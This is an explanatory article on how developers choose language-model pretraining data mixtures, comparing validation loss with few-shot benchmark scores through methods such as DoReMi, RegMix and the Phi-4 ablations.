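# Choosing pretraining data mixtures by few-shot benchmarks or by validation loss

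## Data mixtures, the two signals and the final phase of training

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers pretrain it by feeding it trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words, which a tokenizer cuts from raw text) and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it predicts each next token better. Most of the tokens usually come from web pages, with smaller amounts from code, mathematics, academic papers, encyclopedias and synthetic text, which other language models write. Each source's share has a large effect on what the finished model can do, and nobody knows the best shares in advance.

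Developers usually compare candidate mixtures using one of two measurements, which can lead them to choose different data. Validation loss measures how well a model predicts text that it did not train on. A few-shot benchmark score is the fraction of test questions that a model answers correctly after a prompt with a few solved examples.

### Shares that add up to one

With n sources, a data mixture is a vector k = (k₁, …, kₙ) with no negative entries and a sum of one, where kᵢ is the probability that the next piece of training text comes from source i. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey of the field, write the choice of mixture as two nested problems:

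θ(k) = the parameters that training on mixture k produces

k* = the mixture whose θ(k) has the lowest loss on held-out text

The first line represents a whole training run. The second line scores the result by loss, which already assumes a choice between the two signals. Using a benchmark score instead might give a different k*.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) lists seven sources for the main training stage of OLMo 2, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Web pages make up 95% of the mixture, code about 2%, academic papers 1.5%, and four small sources of science, mathematics and encyclopedia text together make up the last 1.2%. Varying the seven shares in steps of ten percentage points gives 8,008 possible mixtures, and even that grid is too coarse to include the mixture the team used. A training run takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic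 operations, so training the 7-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10²³, which is too expensive to repeat thousands of times.

Developers therefore test mixtures on a proxy run, a smaller or shorter run that stands in for the full one. Training a model a tenth of the size on a tenth of the tokens takes a hundredth of the compute. It is harder to decide what to measure on the proxy run.

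### Validation loss and bits per byte

Take a held-out text of N tokens t₁, …, t_N. The validation loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each token, given the tokens before it:

loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

A model that gives probability 1/16 to every correct token has a loss of ln 16, about 2.77. Some papers report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, here 16.

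Per-token loss depends on how the tokenizer cuts the text, so researchers who compare models with different tokenizers usually divide by length in bytes instead. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for language-model fit, and *Byte Language Models* (2026) both use this conversion, where B is the number of bytes in the text:

bits per byte = (N / B) · loss / ln 2

A loss of 2.77 is 4 bits per token. If the tokens average 4.5 bytes each, that comes to 0.89 bits per byte.

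The correction is imperfect. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) considered untrained models that spread their probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens. Such a model has a loss of log₂ V bits per token. A larger vocabulary raises this loss and lowers the number of tokens per byte, but the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, the untrained models score best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. This matters little for choosing mixtures, because the candidates normally share a tokenizer. N/B is then constant for a given text, and both measures rank the models identically.

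The choice of held-out text is a much larger source of error. The validation set used for Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, has 18,523 documents, which according to *Byte Language Models* come from web crawls, books, Reddit, code, Wikipedia, research papers and several older collections. With different proportions of these sources, a different training mixture may have the lowest loss, because a model tends to predict best the kind of text it has seen most. Loss can also change for trivial reasons. In the Marin project's 8-billion-parameter run, it rose on some held-out sets because their documents ended in a stray space.

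### How a few-shot score comes about

A few-shot prompt looks like this:

```
Question: Which gas do green plants absorb to make sugar?
Answer: carbon dioxide

Question: Which planet is closest to the sun?
Answer: Mercury

Question: Which organ pumps blood around the body?
Answer:
```

The solved examples only show the model the form of the task and don't change its parameters. There are two quite different ways to get an answer from it.

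Likelihood scoring determines the model's choice without having it generate text. The evaluation program appends each option ("the heart", "the lungs", "the liver", "the stomach") in turn, reads the probability the model assigns to it, and counts the most likely option as the model's choice. Every extra token lowers an answer's probability, so evaluators often divide the log-probability by the answer's length. They may also list the options in the prompt under the letters A to D and compare the probabilities of the four letters.

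That last choice can change scores substantially. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) compared the two formats, without solved examples, on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that nearly all have four options. Mixtral-8x7B scored 57% when the program compared answer texts and 81% when it compared letters. Falcon-7B fell from 40% to 26%, which is about what guessing gives. So comparing letters may hide a weak model's ability to answer some of the questions.

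The other way is to let the model generate an answer. A program then extracts the final number and checks it against a reference or, for programming tasks, runs the code on tests. This is closer to how people use models, but it puts small models at a disadvantage because a single mistake in a long solution usually loses all credit for the problem.

### Answer likelihood

Answer likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, is a measure between loss and accuracy. Suppose the correct answer to a question is "the heart". A proxy model gives 0.020 to "the heart", 0.030 to "the lungs", 0.008 to "the liver" and 0.002 to "the stomach", and the remaining 0.94 to strings that are not among the options. A second proxy, trained on another mixture, gives 0.029 to "the heart" and the same probabilities as the first to the other three options. Both proxies get the question wrong,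 so their accuracy on it is the same, although the probability of the correct answer is almost half as high again in the second.

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) define several versions in *DataDecide*, a suite of models trained on 25 different corpora. One is the plain probability of the correct answer. Another divides that probability by the total for all the options, which in the example gives 0.33 for the first proxy and 0.42 for the second. A third is the correct answer's margin over the most likely wrong option.

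The versions differ because the probability of a correct answer depends on both how likely the model is to give any of the options and how likely it is to pick the right one among them. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the answer's negative log probability into a term for each. (A third term, for spelling the answer out, is zero when each option is a single string.) For "the heart", the first proxy's total is 5.64 bits: 4.06 for giving any of the four options and 1.58 for choosing among them. The second proxy's total is 5.11 bits, made up of 3.86 and 1.25. More than a third of the improvement therefore came from the first term, which doesn't affect accuracy. Schaeffer and Koyejo studied changes of tokenizer, not of data, but the same split applies to both. A mixture with more quiz-style text could raise answer likelihood just by making the model more likely to reply in the expected form.

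### Smooth and indirect, or direct and noisy

Validation loss takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly. A held-out set of a few million tokens gives a few million graded measurements, and even a tiny model's loss falls steadily during training. But loss is only loosely related to what people want from a model. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined one network that another researcher had trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenizers. Bits per byte on each benchmark's own text correlated only weakly with the benchmark score. The strongest correlation was −0.30, on the school mathematics test GSM8K. This is indirect evidence about mixtures, since the data never varied, and the benchmark scores were noisy.

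The noise is easy to underestimate. If a model answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, and the questions are a random draw from all those one might have asked, the standard error of the score is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

HumanEval, a popular test of Python programming, has 164 problems. For a model that solves 60% of them, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 164) = 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 52% to 68%. For the difference between two such models with independent errors, the standard error is 5.4 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models question by question, since both face the same easy and hard items. If their results correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 3.8 points, which is still too large for a developer to distinguish two mixtures whose scores differ by three points. Reducing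 the standard error of a single score to one point would take 2,400 questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that such error bars are too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

Benchmark scores vary with the model as well as with the choice of questions. In *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), the ARC-Challenge score of a 1-billion-parameter model ranged over 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints (saved copies). Magnusson and colleagues repeated whole runs, changing only the random seed, and saw standard deviations of up to 2 points. *Signal and Noise* proposes dividing a benchmark's spread across models by its variation over the final checkpoints. Across benchmarks, this signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with how often small models predicted the order of large ones. The developers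 of Olmo 3 used the method to clean up their own test suite (*Olmo 3*, 2025). They dropped BoolQ, a yes-or-no test on which models kept switching between the two answers, and replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full test sets where they could.

A small proxy model that has not yet learned a task with four-option questions scores about 25% on every mixture, the same as guessing, and the small differences between mixtures are due to chance. Answer likelihood is attractive mainly because it can change while accuracy is still at the guessing rate.

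### Why the loss drops at the end

In each training step a program estimates from a batch of text which way to move the parameters, then moves them by that estimate times a number called the learning rate. Developers vary the rate over the run. After a brief warm-up, the common cosine schedule follows

η(t) = η₀ · [ (1 + α)/2 + (1 − α)/2 · cos(πt/T) ]

where η₀ is the peak rate, T the number of steps and α the final rate as a fraction of the peak. With α = 0.1, the usual setting according to Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero* (who got lower loss from a straight line down to zero), the rate stands at 55% of its peak halfway through and at 12% nine tenths of the way.

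The main alternative holds the learning rate constant and then lowers it quickly. *MiniCPM* (2024), a report on a family of small models, named this schedule warmup-stable-decay, or WSD. In its experiments, a decay over the last 10% of tokens was enough, and 2.5% was too little. The decay phase is also called cooldown or annealing, and developers usually call it midtraining if they change the data mixture during it.

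Under WSD, the loss stays high for most of the run, then drops sharply once the learning rate starts to fall. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain the drop by comparing the loss landscape to a steep valley with a river at the bottom. Real progress is movement downstream, which is slow. A high learning rate speeds it up, but because each batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient, the large steps also bounce the model between the hillsides, above the river. Lowering the rate stops the bouncing, so the model settles near the river and the progress it had already made shows up in the loss.

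In a simple model with one steep direction, loss ½hx² and gradient noise of variance σ², oscillation at a small learning rate η settles at an average excess loss of about ησ²/4. Cutting η tenfold removes nine tenths of that excess, even with no progress along the valley floor. Real networks are more complicated, and Wen and colleagues call the valley a conjecture, though they found that the loss along a straight line between two constant-rate checkpoints is valley-shaped.

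One cannot compare checkpoints by their loss when their learning rates differ. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares three schedules and describes a WSD run whose loss was higher throughout its constant phase but ended at essentially the same value as the others. Anyone comparing the runs at 80% of training would have wrongly concluded that WSD was worse. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) warns of the same error in fitting scaling laws, the curves researchers use to predict the results of large runs from small ones. Checkpoints from the middle of a run have had different amounts of decay, so a curve fitted to them is wrong.

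Changing the data mixture during the learning-rate decay makes the drop in loss even harder to interpret. *MiniLingua* (2025), which describes a small model for European languages, raised the share of high-quality text to 30% during the decay and attributes the sharp drop in loss to the new text. The new text can explain at most part of the drop, because loss also drops during the decay when the data stay the same. Separating the two effects requires a control run that decays the learning rate on the old mixture.

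### Why the scarce data go last

Developers save special text for the final phase partly because a short stage can contain a high concentration of it without much repetition. For example, OLMo 2's encyclopedia source holds 3.7 billion tokens. If it made up 5% of a 3.9-trillion-token run, the model would go through it 53 times. The same share of a 50-billion-token midtraining stage, the length of each such run for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, would cover two thirds of the source once. Developers also hope that a model retains best what it was trained on last. And a brief cooldown takes little enough compute to use as a test of a single source.

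*MiniCPM* gives early evidence that the practice helps. It ran the final learning-rate decay twice from the same 2.4-billion-parameter checkpoint, once on ordinary data and once with high-quality and instruction-style text mixed in, then gave both versions the same fine-tuning. With the added text, the score on MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge, rose from 44.6 to 50.9, and the score on GSM8K rose from 27.7 to 42.3. On a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the MMLU gain was smaller and GSM8K fell slightly. No run spread the same text over the whole of training, so the comparison doesn't show whether adding it at the end was better than adding it throughout.

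One argument against saving the best data for last is that the learning rate multiplies every update, so text that arrives when the rate is low changes the model less. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, sorted the training text of 1.5-billion-parameter models from worst to best. This clearly beat random order at a constant learning rate, but most of the advantage disappeared under the usual decay. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, find the same conflict between late placement and learning rate decay in a mathematical model, where clean data belong late because they reduce the noise left at the end.

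*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tests when to introduce a fixed budget of mathematical text, using more than 250 runs. When the learning rate fell throughout the late stage, introducing the mathematics early, alongside web text, worked better. When the learning rate was constant, saving all of the mathematics for the end gave the lowest loss on held-out mathematics. In all 19 sweeps over the length of the decay, the best schedule kept the learning rate high after the new text entered and lowered it only over the last 10 to 40% of the period that followed. These are loss results on small models, but they mean that a developer who ranks late-stage data under one learning rate schedule cannot assume the ranking holds under another.

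### Measuring whether a proxy gets the order right

A developer rarely needs to know a mixture's exact final score. The order of the candidates is enough. Take four invented mixtures, with made-up full-scale results and two measurements from a proxy run:

| Mixture | Full-scale accuracy | Proxy accuracy | Proxy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 33% | 3.10 |
| B | 50% | 35% | 3.17 |
| C | 47% | 31% | 3.12 |
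| D | 45% | 29% | 3.15 |

Magnusson and colleagues define decision accuracy as the fraction of pairs that the proxy puts in the same order as the full-scale runs. Random guessing would get half right on average. The four mixtures make six pairs. Ranking by proxy accuracy reverses only A and B, so it gets five of six right, or 83%. Ranking by proxy loss, where lower is better, puts B last. This reverses B's order with both C and D, so it gets four of six right, or 67%.

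Rank correlation expresses the same agreement on a scale from −1 to 1. When there are no ties, Kendall's version is twice the decision accuracy minus one, which gives 0.67 for proxy accuracy and 0.33 for proxy loss. Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is each mixture's difference in rank and n is the number of mixtures. It gives 0.8 and 0.4, respectively.

Proxy accuracy does better on all of these measures, but a developer who followed it would have trained on B, while following the loss would have led to A, the best mixture. Decision accuracy weighs every pair equally, including pairs of low-ranked mixtures that nobody cares about, and it ignores the size of each mistake (here, two points). It also depends on which full-scale result is treated as the truth. *DataDecide* uses full-scale benchmark accuracy, so a proxy measured by loss has to predict a different quantity, while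 a proxy measured by accuracy only has to predict the same quantity at a larger scale.

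## RegMix and the choice of held-out text

Early developers mostly set the shares by hand. OpenAI gave Wikipedia extra weight in GPT-3's training data because it considered the text high quality. The proportions of the Pile, a public collection of 22 sources used in much mixture research, were also chosen by judgement. Two papers from 2021 briefly describe more systematic methods. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, which introduced DeepMind's Gopher model, fixed Wikipedia at 2% of the mixture and code at 3%, then tried seven ways of dividing the rest among books, news and two collections of web pages. They write that they tuned for "downstream performance", but they compared the mixtures by loss on four held-out sets. More books lowered the loss on LAMBADA, a set of passages from novels, and more of the web collection C4 lowered the loss on C4. They settled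 on a mixture that did well on all four. Du, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *GLaM*, based the mixture weights for Google's GLaM model on how each source performed in a smaller model, and avoided over-sampling small sources such as Wikipedia.

### DoReMi and excess loss

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) subtracts a reference model's loss from the new model's loss on each source and gives more weight to sources where the difference is large. Weighting by the new model's loss alone would waste data on text that stays hard to predict however much of it a model reads. If both models do badly on a source, the text is probably just unpredictable, but if only the new model does badly, it still has something to learn from that source.

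The method has three steps. Researchers train a small reference model on some starting mixture. Then they train a proxy model of the same size, and after each batch the program computes an excess loss for every source i:

λᵢ = average over the source's tokens of max(proxy loss − reference loss, 0)

The method multiplies each source's weight by exp(λᵢ), where λᵢ is the source's excess loss, and rescales the weights to add up to one. For example, two equally weighted sources with excess losses of 0.3 and 0.1 would move to 55% and 45%. The average of the weights over the proxy run becomes the data mixture. The researchers then discard the proxy and train the full-size model on that mixture in the ordinary way.

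Xie and colleagues trained two 280-million-parameter models to choose a mixture of the Pile for an 8-billion-parameter model, using 8% of the compute needed to train the larger model. Compared with the Pile's default weights, the new mixture raised the average one-shot score on five question-answering and reading tests from 20.0% to 26.6%. The model reached the default's final score after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Loss fell on all 22 sources, even though the share of ArXiv papers dropped from 10.5% to 0.4%. The researchers guess that very predictable and very unpredictable sources both need few examples, which frees tokens for sources in between that help on every source.

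A second experiment is better evidence for loss as a signal. On GLaM's data, Xie and colleagues could compare their weights with the ones that Du and colleagues had tuned, which they describe as fitted to benchmark tasks, some of them in the evaluation itself. DoReMi never used a benchmark. After two rounds it gave 51% to web pages, 22% to conversations and 17% to books, where Du and colleagues had 42%, 28% and 20%, and the resulting 8-billion-parameter model scored about as well as one trained on the tuned weights. (After one round it had only matched a model trained on equal shares.)

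The method is unstable, though. On the Pile, the smaller proxies gave a weight of 61% to Pile-CC, a broad sample of web pages from the Common Crawl archive, but proxies of 1 billion parameters gave it 12%. Most of the difference went to OpenWebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, and to medical abstracts. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on this mixture gained only 2.3 points over the default. Xie and colleagues suspect that their optimiser works less well on larger proxies.

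### A formula from shares to loss

DoReMi produces one mixture without predicting how any other would do. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, looked for a formula that gives the loss of every possible mixture. They started with models of 70 and 160 million parameters trained on five blends of code and web pages. After they subtracted a constant from the loss on either kind of text, the logarithm of what remained fell on a straight line when plotted against the share of that text. Of the four ways they tried to extend this to more sources, they adopted

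Lᵢ(r) = cᵢ + kᵢ · exp( Σⱼ tᵢⱼ rⱼ )

Here rⱼ is the share of source j in training and Lᵢ is the loss on held-out text of kind i. The constant cᵢ is the part of the loss that no change of mixture can remove, and kᵢ scales the rest. The coefficient tᵢⱼ measures the effect of source j on the loss for text i, and it is negative if the source lowers that loss. With three sources, the researchers fitted the formula to 24 mixtures and tested it on eight others. The average error was 0.008 for loss on web pages and 0.037 for loss on code, which varied far more between mixtures.

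Other studies had found that the ranking of mixtures changes with scale, so Ye and colleagues did not assume that the best mixture for a small model is also the best for a large one. They trained models of 70 to 410 million parameters on 20 mixtures, used scaling laws to extrapolate each mixture's loss to a model of 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and fitted the formula to the extrapolated values. Chen and colleagues point out that errors accumulate when one fit is based on the results of another. Even so, the method improved on the default mixture of RedPajama, the open corpus used for training. On held-out text from the Pile, the chosen mixture reached the default's final loss after 73% of the steps, and Ye and colleagues estimate that the default would have needed 48% more steps to match the chosen mixture's final loss.

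That saving is in loss on one particular validation set. If a fraction sᵢ of the held-out text is of kind i, the quantity to minimise is

L(r) = Σᵢ sᵢ Lᵢ(r)

and somebody has to choose the fractions sᵢ. An invented example shows how much depends on them. Suppose a developer has only web text and code, r is the share of web text in training, and the two losses follow the law:

web loss = 2.5 + 0.6 · exp(−2r)

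code loss = 1.0 + 0.8 · exp(−3(1 − r))

If web text makes up a fraction w of the held-out set, setting the derivative of the weighted loss to zero gives the best share:

r = [ 3 + ln( w / (2(1 − w)) ) ] / 5

When web text and code count equally in the validation loss, the best mixture is 46% web. The best web share rises to 90% when web text counts for 90% of the loss and falls to 2% when it counts for 10%. Raising the web share from 46% to 90% lowers the web loss from 2.74 to 2.60 and raises the code loss from 1.16 to 1.59. Each mixture is optimal for its own held-out set, so the best mixture would depend heavily on the choice of held-out text even with a perfect formula and unlimited compute.

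### RegMix step by step

In *REGMIX*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) put more effort into choosing the held-out text than their predecessors did. Their search method, RegMix, is the simplest of the three. They applied it to the 17 sources of the Pile without copyright problems.

1. They drew 512 random mixtures, some spread almost evenly and some concentrated on a few sources, with larger sources likely to get larger shares. On each mixture they trained a model of 1 million parameters (not counting the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers) for 1 billion tokens.
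2. They fitted a regression that takes the 17 shares as input and predicts the validation loss. A plain linear regression worked fairly well. LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, worked better.
3. They had the regression predict the loss of a huge number of new mixtures, which is nearly free: a million predictions take less than ten seconds on an ordinary processor. They averaged the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss.
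4. They trained a model of 1 billion parameters on that average for 25 billion tokens.

The 512 proxy runs together took about 2% of the compute of the final training run, and a tenth of what Liu and colleagues estimate for DoReMi. They can also run in parallel. For the same total number of tokens, 512 proxies trained on 0.2 billion tokens each gave better predictions than 128 proxies trained on 0.8 billion each.

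RegMix assumes that mixtures keep their order as models grow, an assumption that Ye and colleagues declined to make. Liu and colleagues tested it by training 64 models of 1 billion parameters on 64 other mixtures. The regression fitted to the tiny models predicted how these larger models would rank by loss on Pile-CC, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The mixture that RegMix chose had a lower loss than any of the 64. This is about as strong a result as one could expect from a search by loss across a thousandfold difference in model size, and benchmark accuracy could hardly have served as the target for the tiny models.

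### Why Pile-CC

Liu and colleagues also measured each of the 64 larger models' loss on every part of the Pile and its scores on 13 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense, reading and simple science, and correlated the two. Loss on Pile-CC followed the scores more closely than loss on Wikipedia, which they had expected to do best because it is carefully written and many benchmark questions come from it. The correlation between Pile-CC loss and scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short description, was close to 1. When they repeated the analysis on pages from 100 individual websites, more than 85% of the sites, including a video game site, gave nearly the same pattern as Pile-CC. Their explanation is that web pages cover so many subjects.

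Liu and colleagues therefore made Pile-CC loss the target of the regression. This is reasonable, but it means that benchmark scores influenced a search that appears to use only loss. They also judged the result on nearly the same benchmarks that they had used to justify the target. The 2% figure leaves out the 64 larger models, which took roughly 3,000 times as much compute as the proxies. Another developer can avoid training those larger models by adopting Pile-CC loss, as long as the benchmarks they care about resemble these.

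The resulting mixture was 87% Pile-CC. Another 6% came from the chat logs of Ubuntu users, which nobody would have guessed, and 2% from medical abstracts. Code from GitHub, mathematics problems and the programming forum Stack Exchange each rounded to zero. The average scores on 14 benchmarks were as follows:

| Mixture of the Pile | Average score |
|---|---|
| Default weights, set by hand | 45.1 |
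| DoReMi | 46.8 |
| Pile-CC only | 46.8 |
| RegMix | 47.3 |

Training on web pages alone, without any search, gave most of the gain over the default weights. Liu and colleagues also ran a different evaluation program on five runs per mixture. RegMix again came first, with 41.5 against 41.2 for Pile-CC alone, but each average had a standard deviation of 0.2 or 0.3, so its advantage over web text is much less certain than its advantage over the hand-set default weights. The latter is solid. It held for models of 7 billion parameters, and Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *REGMIX-D*, got almost the same averages when they repeated the 1-billion-parameter comparison (44.8 for the default, 47.1 for DoReMi and 47.4 for RegMix).

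The benchmarks could not have shown what the model lost by training on almost no code or mathematics. Liu and colleagues left out GSM8K because models of this size solve almost none of its problems, and they did not correlate losses with MMLU, on which these models score close to the guessing rate. They did not test programming either, so their results don't show whether the mixture would suit a larger model that has to write programs.

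To test whether RegMix does more than show that training on web pages helps predict web pages, Liu and colleagues removed Pile-CC from the training data and searched for the mixture of the other 16 sources with the lowest Pile-CC loss. The regression still ranked unseen mixtures for tiny models with a correlation of 0.95, and the chosen mixture gave a lower Pile-CC loss than the baselines did. The search can therefore find good substitutes for text that is missing from training. This comparison measured only loss, so it does not show whether benchmark scores would also have improved.

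Zhao and colleagues extended the method to mixtures that change during training. They measure each proxy's loss at several points in the run instead of only at the end, and use the regression to predict how much each mixture would lower the loss over the next stretch. With five changes of mixture and 512 proxies, the average score rose from 47.4 to 48.4. They too optimized only for Pile-CC loss, which they name as a limitation.

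### Loss on other kinds of text

Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared different held-out texts in *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*. For models of 510 million parameters trained on various mixtures of the seven sources in the SlimPajama corpus, they measured the loss on each source and on benchmark-like text, which consisted of questions from four benchmarks followed by their correct answers, sometimes after one or five solved examples. The loss covered the whole text, not only the answers, so it is a broader measure than answer likelihood. They then correlated these losses with average accuracy on ten other benchmarks, including TriviaQA, HellaSwag and LAMBADA. A positive number in the table means that models with lower loss tended to have higher accuracy.

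| Held-out text | Rank correlation with average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Benchmark-like text | 0.84 |
| C4 (web pages) | 0.77 |
| CommonCrawl (web pages) | 0.74 |
| Books | 0.57 |
| Average over all seven sources | 0.28 |
| Wikipedia | 0.05 |
| Stack Exchange | −0.09 |
| ArXiv | −0.23 |
| GitHub | −0.34 |

The average validation loss over training sources, which several earlier methods minimised, is a poor guide here for much the same reason as in the invented example. It gives GitHub, ArXiv and Stack Exchange as much weight as every other source. Because the shares of a mixture add up to one, a model that predicts code unusually well has usually been trained on less ordinary prose, and none of the ten benchmarks involves programming. If some did, the correlation for GitHub would probably be very different.

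Loss on plain web text predicts benchmark accuracy nearly as well as loss on text written in the style of a benchmark. On the five tests where the model has to generate its answer, loss on CommonCrawl and loss on benchmark-like text both had a correlation of about 0.63 with accuracy. This agrees with what Liu and colleagues found on the Pile, though they used different data and mostly different tests.

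Belenki and colleagues then chose mixtures for three different targets and trained a model of 1 billion parameters on each for 100 billion tokens. To predict the loss of a mixture they first trained one small "expert" model on each source. Averaging the experts' probabilities for each next token, weighted by the shares, roughly imitates a model trained on the mixture, and doing so requires no further training. When they added these estimates to a linear regression fitted to only 25 proxy runs, its rank correlation with the true average loss over both kinds of text went from 0.65 to 0.95. The search itself therefore worked well, and what separated the final models was the target:

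| Mixture | Perplexity, seven sources | Perplexity, benchmark-like text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares proportional to source size | 8.45 | 20.8 | 37.0% |
| DoReMi | 8.16 | 22.3 | 36.4% |
| Lowest loss on the seven sources | 8.04 | 22.9 | 35.2% |
| Lowest loss on benchmark-like text | 10.44 | 20.0 | 38.2% |
| Lowest sum of the two losses | 9.26 | 20.6 | 38.3% |

The mixture with the best loss on the training sources had the worst accuracy in the table, below even sampling each source in proportion to its size. The mixture optimized for benchmark-like text had a much worse loss on the training sources than any other, but it was 3 points more accurate than the first mixture. The same search produced both mixtures, and each did well on the loss it was optimized for. Each row is a single model, so the 0.1-point difference between the last two is not meaningful, but ranking the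 five mixtures by benchmark-like loss gives almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

The choice of held-out text also affects how small the proxies can be. Belenki and colleagues ranked 55 mixtures with proxies of different sizes and compared the results with models of 510 million parameters. When they ranked by loss on CommonCrawl alone, even the smallest proxies, with 70 million parameters (2.6 million without the embeddings), did well, which supports RegMix's use of tiny models. The smallest proxies were substantially less accurate when they had to rank mixtures correctly on three average losses at once (over the training sources, the benchmark-like text, and both together), so Belenki and colleagues moved up to 280 million parameters. A developer who wants a model to be good at code and mathematics as well as prose needs a held-out set that includes all three, and probably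 larger proxies than RegMix used. Olmix, the method behind the mixture for Olmo 3, keeps RegMix's regression but fits it to the correct answers of benchmark questions, including code and mathematics questions.

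## Phi-4 and the shares of synthetic, web and code data

In RegMix, Liu and colleagues minimised loss and arrived at a mixture that was 87% web pages. For Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model released in December 2024, Microsoft took 15% of the training tokens from web pages and at least 55% from text written by other language models. The two results don't contradict each other, because RegMix had no synthetic text to choose from. Microsoft also compared mixtures by their scores on eight benchmarks instead of by loss. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) gives no validation loss for any of these runs, so we can't tell whether minimising loss would have led to a different mixture.

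### Models trained without web pages

Much of Phi-4's synthetic text began as an excerpt from a web page, a book or a code repository, which a language model turned into an exercise, a discussion or a worked solution. The team counted direct rewrites of web pages as a separate source. Abdin and colleagues argue that a model learns more easily from synthetic text because every token follows from the ones before it, whereas a person may write the answer to a problem before the reasoning. They also point out that synthetic text resembles the answers users will later ask for. It also resembles benchmark questions, so choosing a mixture by benchmark scores may favour synthetic text partly because of its form.

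Phi-4's predecessor, Phi-3, trained first on mostly filtered web pages and then on a mixture of mainly synthetic text. In small versions of that second phase, the team trained two models on the same number of tokens. One went through a fixed set of synthetic text 4 times and read fresh web pages for the rest. The other went through the synthetic text 12 times, read fewer web pages, and scored higher on MMLU.

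The team then trained two 13-billion-parameter models without any web pages, going through each source more than 20 times. The model trained on synthetic text alone scored 12.1 points higher than the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 on HumanEval and 4.9 points higher on MATH, a set of competition problems, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the model has to answer from memory. For the second model, web rewrites made up half the training text, and the TriviaQA gap shrank to 7.7 points, presumably because many facts survive rewriting.

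Both models also used newer synthetic text than Phi-3, so the missing web pages can't explain every difference. The results also show that an average can hide a large weakness. The model trained only on synthetic text beat Phi-3 by an average of 1.8 points over the eight tests, even though it scored much lower on trivia.

### Five mixtures and eight tests

To choose the mixture, the team trained models of 7 billion parameters for 1 trillion tokens each. It fixed the combined share of code and "targeted acquisitions", such as academic papers, books and forums, at 25%, and varied how the other 75% was split among synthetic text, filtered web pages and web rewrites. Each run took about a twentieth of the compute used to train Phi-4, so five of them took about a quarter. RegMix's tiny proxy models took far less compute, but they would have scored close to zero on mathematics and programming.

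Raw pretrained models are bad at following instructions about answer format, so the team mostly put solved examples in the prompts. It used likelihood scoring for MMLU (five examples), ARC-Challenge (one) and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On the other tests the models generated their answers, after one example for TriviaQA, three for the Python test MBPP, four for MATH and eight for GSM8K. Abdin and colleagues don't give the number of examples for HumanEval.

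The table shows how four alternative mixtures scored relative to the one Microsoft chose, in percentage points. The column names show which sources each alternative favoured, but Abdin and colleagues do not publish the exact splits for the last three.

| Test | Equal thirds | Synthetic | Synthetic and rewrites | Synthetic and web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −3.3 | +3.3 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | −3.6 | +3.7 | +1.2 | +0.9 |
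| ARC-Challenge | +0.6 | +1.9 | +1.6 | +0.3 |
| MATH | −5.4 | +4.0 | +1.2 | −0.7 |
| GSM8K | −5.8 | +2.1 | +1.5 | −0.7 |
| HumanEval | −1.2 | −6.1 | −1.2 | −4.3 |
| MBPP | −2.0 | +0.4 | +1.6 | −2.0 |
| TriviaQA | +3.3 | −3.0 | −3.7 | +6.9 |
| Average | −2.2 | +0.8 | +0.4 | 0.0 |

The synthetic-heavy mixture scored 0.8 points higher on average than the one Microsoft chose for Phi-4. Microsoft chose the lower-scoring mixture to protect factual knowledge, on which the mixtures with the most synthetic text did worse.

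That motive is reasonable, but it doesn't fully explain the choice. The average gives TriviaQA a weight of one eighth, and no weight would put the chosen mixture first if the other seven tests shared the rest equally. Below about 19%, the synthetic-heavy mixture wins, and above that, the mixture of synthetic text and web pages does. The chosen mixture draws level with the synthetic-heavy one at 31%, but there the mixture of synthetic text and web pages beats both by 1.4 points. The chosen mixture beat all four alternatives only on HumanEval. The team wanted a balance between abilities, which no single average expresses. It also consulted PhiBench, an internal set of original questions, but did not publish these mixtures' scores on it.

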